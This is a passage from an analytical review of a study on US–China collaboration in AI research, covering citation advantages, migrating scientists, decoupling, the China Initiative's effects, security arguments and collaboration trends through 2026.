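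*The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research* (Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller, 2024) offers a closer comparison. It covers 397,967 papers that used AI in the life sciences between 2000 and 2022. International papers received 21% more citations from life science articles in general and 7% more from clinical ones, after controls for the lead author's country, team size and year. This comparison did not control for the lead author's institution, so stronger universities may account for some of the difference. The study supports the idea that international AI papers receive more citations, but it covers every combination of countries, not only China and the US, and has the same difficulty separating the effect of collaboration from differences in who chooses to collaborate.

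The number of countries on a paper may also affect its impact. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, across all fields from 2010 to 2019, papers from four or more countries generally received more citations than those from two or three. AlShebli and colleagues' joint papers involve at least two countries, and some must involve more, while many of the papers they are matched to involve only one. Part of the premium may therefore come from international teamwork in general rather than from the China–US pairing.

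An event that broke up collaborations for reasons unrelated to the researchers' ability would provide better causal evidence than any of these comparisons. The China Initiative comes close to such an event. Qiu and colleagues cite two 2024 working papers, one by Aghion and colleagues and one by Flynn and colleagues, as evidence that the initiative harmed American and Chinese scientists about equally.

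## What does the study say about decoupling, and how has it been received?

AlShebli and colleagues argue against decoupling, the deliberate or gradual separation of the two countries' research, talent and technology. They reason that if collaboration raises a paper's impact at all, policies that discourage it harm research. Their recommendation covers migration as well as joint research, but they don't propose particular policies.

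They also say that joint research can be judged from a national perspective, by what it does for a country's competitiveness, security and prestige, or from a global perspective, by whether it advances knowledge for everyone's benefit. They concede that joint work may have spillovers that harm a country's interests, so their case rests mainly on the global view. Citations suit that view fairly well, because a citation counts the same wherever it comes from, but a security official can learn very little from them about which country gained more.

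### Scientists who move

The argument extends to migration because scientists who change countries keep working with people in the one they left. China and the United States were each the largest source of AI scientists moving to the other. The team counted a move when someone who had published AI papers from one country began publishing them from the other. This excludes a student who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford before publishing anything, so the figures probably miss a large share of the people who moved to American laboratories.

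To measure collaboration after a move, the team matched movers to scientists in their new country who hadn't come from the other country but had similar career lengths, publication counts and citations in the year of the move.

| Measure | Moved from the US to China | Moved from China to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with coauthors in the country they left | 54.45% | 42.21% |
| Same measure for matched scientists who had not moved | 2.78% | 1.46% |
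| Rate just after the move | 57% | 45% |
| Rate about ten years later | 36% | 51% |
| Came from a top-100 institution | 27% | 29% |
| Joined a top-100 institution | 20% | 37% |

As expected, people who have worked in a country have far more coauthors there, with a nearly 20-fold gap for moves to China and a nearly 30-fold gap for moves to the United States. Some papers published just after a move must come from projects that began before it, which would raise the early rates.

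The authors expected these links to fade as movers found local partners. That happened in China but not in the United States, where the rate rose over the decade. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps Chinese AI research grew so quickly that people who had left China had more potential partners there every year. The makeup of the sample could also explain it, since the data end in 2021 and only people who moved by about 2011 could have ten full years of papers afterwards.

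According to a program that infers ancestry from names, 98.8% of the movers who went to the United States and 96.0% of those who went to China have Asian ancestry. Policies that make scientists of Chinese origin feel unwelcome are therefore likely to affect the people who do most to maintain these links. It is harder to say how much such policies would reduce joint research, because the article doesn't report what share of all joint papers the movers wrote.

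### Which country has more to lose?

AlShebli and colleagues also looked at each country's work with other leading producers of AI research. U.S.-led papers had more impact with coauthors in Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada, and the most with coauthors in China. China-led papers, however, had more impact with coauthors in India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada than with coauthors in the United States.

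The authors suggest that the United States may have more to lose from decoupling, since it would lose its best partner while China would keep five partners better than the United States. They say this possibility needs further research.

A ranking by impact per paper does not account for how many papers each partnership produces. Jassem (2025), in *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, reports that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. The United Kingdom and Australia were a distant second and third among China's partners. China might get more citations per paper from working with Australians, but it would need far more Australian coauthors to replace its American ones.

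For 2018, multiplying each country's number of joint papers by their average citation advantage over matched papers gives roughly 27,900 extra citations for U.S.-led papers (4,716 × 5.91) and 13,000 for China-led ones (3,699 × 3.51). The United States gained about twice as much if collaboration caused the whole advantage and if the advantage also applied to joint papers that had no match. But U.S.-led papers collect far more citations in total, so the two gains may be much closer as shares of each country's citations.

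Whether China could rely on its other partners also depends on whether they are moving closer to it. Gallo and colleagues found that India, South Korea, Australia and Canada all drew closer to China in AI research between 2000 and 2021, and that India and South Korea also moved away from the United States. Only the United Kingdom moved away from China. These findings support the suggestion by Rahwan and colleagues that China could rely on other partners. But the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries in the last five years of the data, compared with China's 17, so it has a wider choice of partners.

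Toney and Flagg (2021), in *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, used a simpler test across all fields of science. They removed the papers each country wrote with a given partner and counted what remained. Removing papers written with the United States reduced China's 2019 output by 84,299 papers, or 4%. The brief's other figures imply that the same papers were about 11% of American output, so by this measure the United States depends more on the collaboration than China does.

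Much of that difference may come from the database, which includes a large Chinese collection whose papers rarely have foreign authors. Only 7% of China's papers in the database have foreign co-authors, compared with 19% in Scopus, a more selective index. If the share written with Americans is higher in Scopus by the same ratio, it would be about 11% of China's output there, and the two countries would look equally dependent.

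Paper counts also don't measure quality. Toney and Flagg conclude that China would lose a significant number of highly cited papers without its foreign partners. *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output*, a later brief from the same Georgetown centre, CSET, notes that the citation gap between international and domestic work was largest for China. So across science as a whole, China seems to have at least as much to lose as the United States.

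### What happened after the 2018 restrictions

Deleting papers from a database can't show how researchers respond to losing a collaborator, because they may find another or work alone. The China Initiative and the NIH investigations offer a better test, although neither study of their effects examines AI separately.

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans and with no Europeans to those who had worked closely with Europeans and with no Americans. Both groups faced the same conditions in China, but only the first was exposed to the American restrictions. After 2018, the first group's yearly citations fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and the number of papers they published in leading journals fell by about 9%. They found new coauthors, but these were weaker. The losses were greatest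 for the most cited researchers, in fields that Americans dominated, and where the American coauthor had usually been the last author.

The total effect on China is less certain. The citations lost by the 23,662 researchers in the exposed group came to about 1.4% of China's citations in 2017. Aghion and colleagues extend the result to every Chinese researcher and estimate that China lost about 4% of its papers but 20% of those in leading journals. The larger figure assumes that everyone suffered in proportion to the collaborations they lost, as the most dependent researchers did, so it is probably too high. They call the overall effect "relatively modest" because China's output kept growing. They also mention a similarly designed study by Li and Wang that found a considerably smaller effect.

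*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that American scientists were harmed too. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had previously published with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the first group published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers relative to the second, but citations to those papers fell by 10.1%. Scientists of Asian descent fared worse than others. In interviews, scientists described lost funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects there.

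Aghion and colleagues think the harm per affected researcher was similar in the two countries. But they think the total harm was probably larger in China, because about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American coauthors in 2018, while only 99,000 American researchers had Chinese coauthors. AlShebli and colleagues suggest the opposite for AI. AI could be an exception, because Chinese researchers are particularly strong in that field.

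These results also make it more plausible that collaboration itself raises impact, because the researchers didn't choose to lose their partners. But the results don't isolate the effect of having a coauthor, since the restrictions also left people with less money, fewer students and more worry.

### The security case

Supporters of restrictions ask whether joint research helps a rival. Announcing the China Initiative in 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that "Chinese economic espionage against the United States has been increasing". The National Security Commission on AI wrote in 2021 that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". If AI is a contest, a project that benefits both countries can still be a mistake for the leading country, because it may help the other catch up.

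The history of Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft founded in China in 1998, supports both views. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe how a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. They also note that such ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory was a great success for the world as a whole, but an American official might think it harmed the United States by helping a competitor.

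One reply is that published papers are open to everyone, so a ban on joint authorship wouldn't stop anyone in China from reading American work. But coauthors also share unpublished data, code and practical know-how. A stronger reply is that knowledge flows both ways. Min and colleagues found that China's lag behind the United States in AI research topics had disappeared by 2018. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* adds that cutting ties would make it harder for Americans to learn from frontier research in China and to judge how advanced it is. This argument from national interest may persuade officials who care little about global science.

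According to Aghion and colleagues, only a small share of the cases linked to the China Initiative included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many involved researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or income. Undisclosed funding is a problem, but universities can require disclosure without discouraging joint research.

Citation counts can't settle the dispute, because they don't measure technology transfer or military use, and how often a paper is cited may not reflect its military value. CSET points out that military and commercial researchers publish less, so some of the most sensitive work never appears in the data. AlShebli and colleagues have estimated one benefit of collaboration, but a government would also have to weigh security risks that their study didn't examine.

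### What has changed since 2021

The study's data may end near the high point of collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and describe 2017 to 2021 as a period of "peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain". They call the years since a "strategic bifurcation", in which political intervention has increasingly shaped who works with whom.

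The decline began earlier in science as a whole. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science, finds that American coauthorship with mainland China has fallen since 2019. China has meanwhile expanded its work with other regions. Its joint output with the Middle East was 2.76 times as large in 2020–2024 as in the previous five years.

The two countries are still closely connected in AI. According to Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), which uses data up to 2024, China is the leading AI research collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (January 2026), the reporter Will Knight used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to examine the papers from the latest NeurIPS conference. He found that 141 of 5,290 papers had authors at both American and Chinese institutions,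 compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

These percentages aren't comparable with the study's figure of about 6%, because their denominator includes papers from every country. They also cover only two years of one prestigious conference, which is too little to establish a trend. But they do show that joint work in leading AI research had not collapsed by the end of 2025.

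In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that China and the United States are extending their lead over other countries in producing and attracting top AI researchers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more of these researchers now work in China than in the United States, and that Peking and Tsinghua universities top the ranking of workplaces.

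AlShebli and colleagues had already found that China had more AI scientists than the United States, but the United States still had a much larger share of the most cited papers. If China now has more elite scientists too, American laboratories may have more to gain from Chinese partners than they did in 2018, and Chinese laboratories may need American ones less.

### Who has cited the study?

Researchers who study the geography of science have cited the article or its preprint, sometimes for claims broader than its findings. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2024) cites the preprint for the claim that US–China collaborations "disproportionately benefit science as a whole", but the preprint is about AI and can't support a claim about all of science. The citation also isn't independent, because James Evans is an author of both works.

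Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to identify who led each of nearly six million international papers. The model used traits such as experience and past publications rather than author order. In papers written by Chinese and American teams, the share of leaders based in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. The researchers expect the two countries to reach parity in AI before 2030.

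Gallo and colleagues cite the published article, along with two other studies, as evidence that cross-border collaboration "produces high-quality science". This claim rests on the assumptions that citations measure quality and that collaboration causes the citation premium, both of which are open to doubt. Their own findings about the separation of the two countries don't depend on this claim.

Others have written on the study's theme, but that is not evidence that it influenced them. In its brief, the Quincy Institute defends scientific ties in general. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recommends joint research on how to govern AI, at a time when American policy treats AI as a strategic export.

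Bucknall and colleagues, who examine US–China cooperation on AI safety in detail, don't cite the study. This is understandable because they are asking a different question. AlShebli and colleagues count a joint paper the same whether it makes AI systems safer or more powerful. One omission is also weak evidence of how the whole field of AI governance has received the study.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research can be shared between rivals without helping either build dangerous systems, revealing secrets or creating openings for sabotage. Some safety research carries these risks. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for instance, can make it more capable as well as safer, and testing whether a model could help build weapons may expose classified knowledge. The researchers consider shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems especially suitable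 for cooperation.

Some of this cooperation already exists. China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign coauthors. Governments can also cooperate without joint research. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
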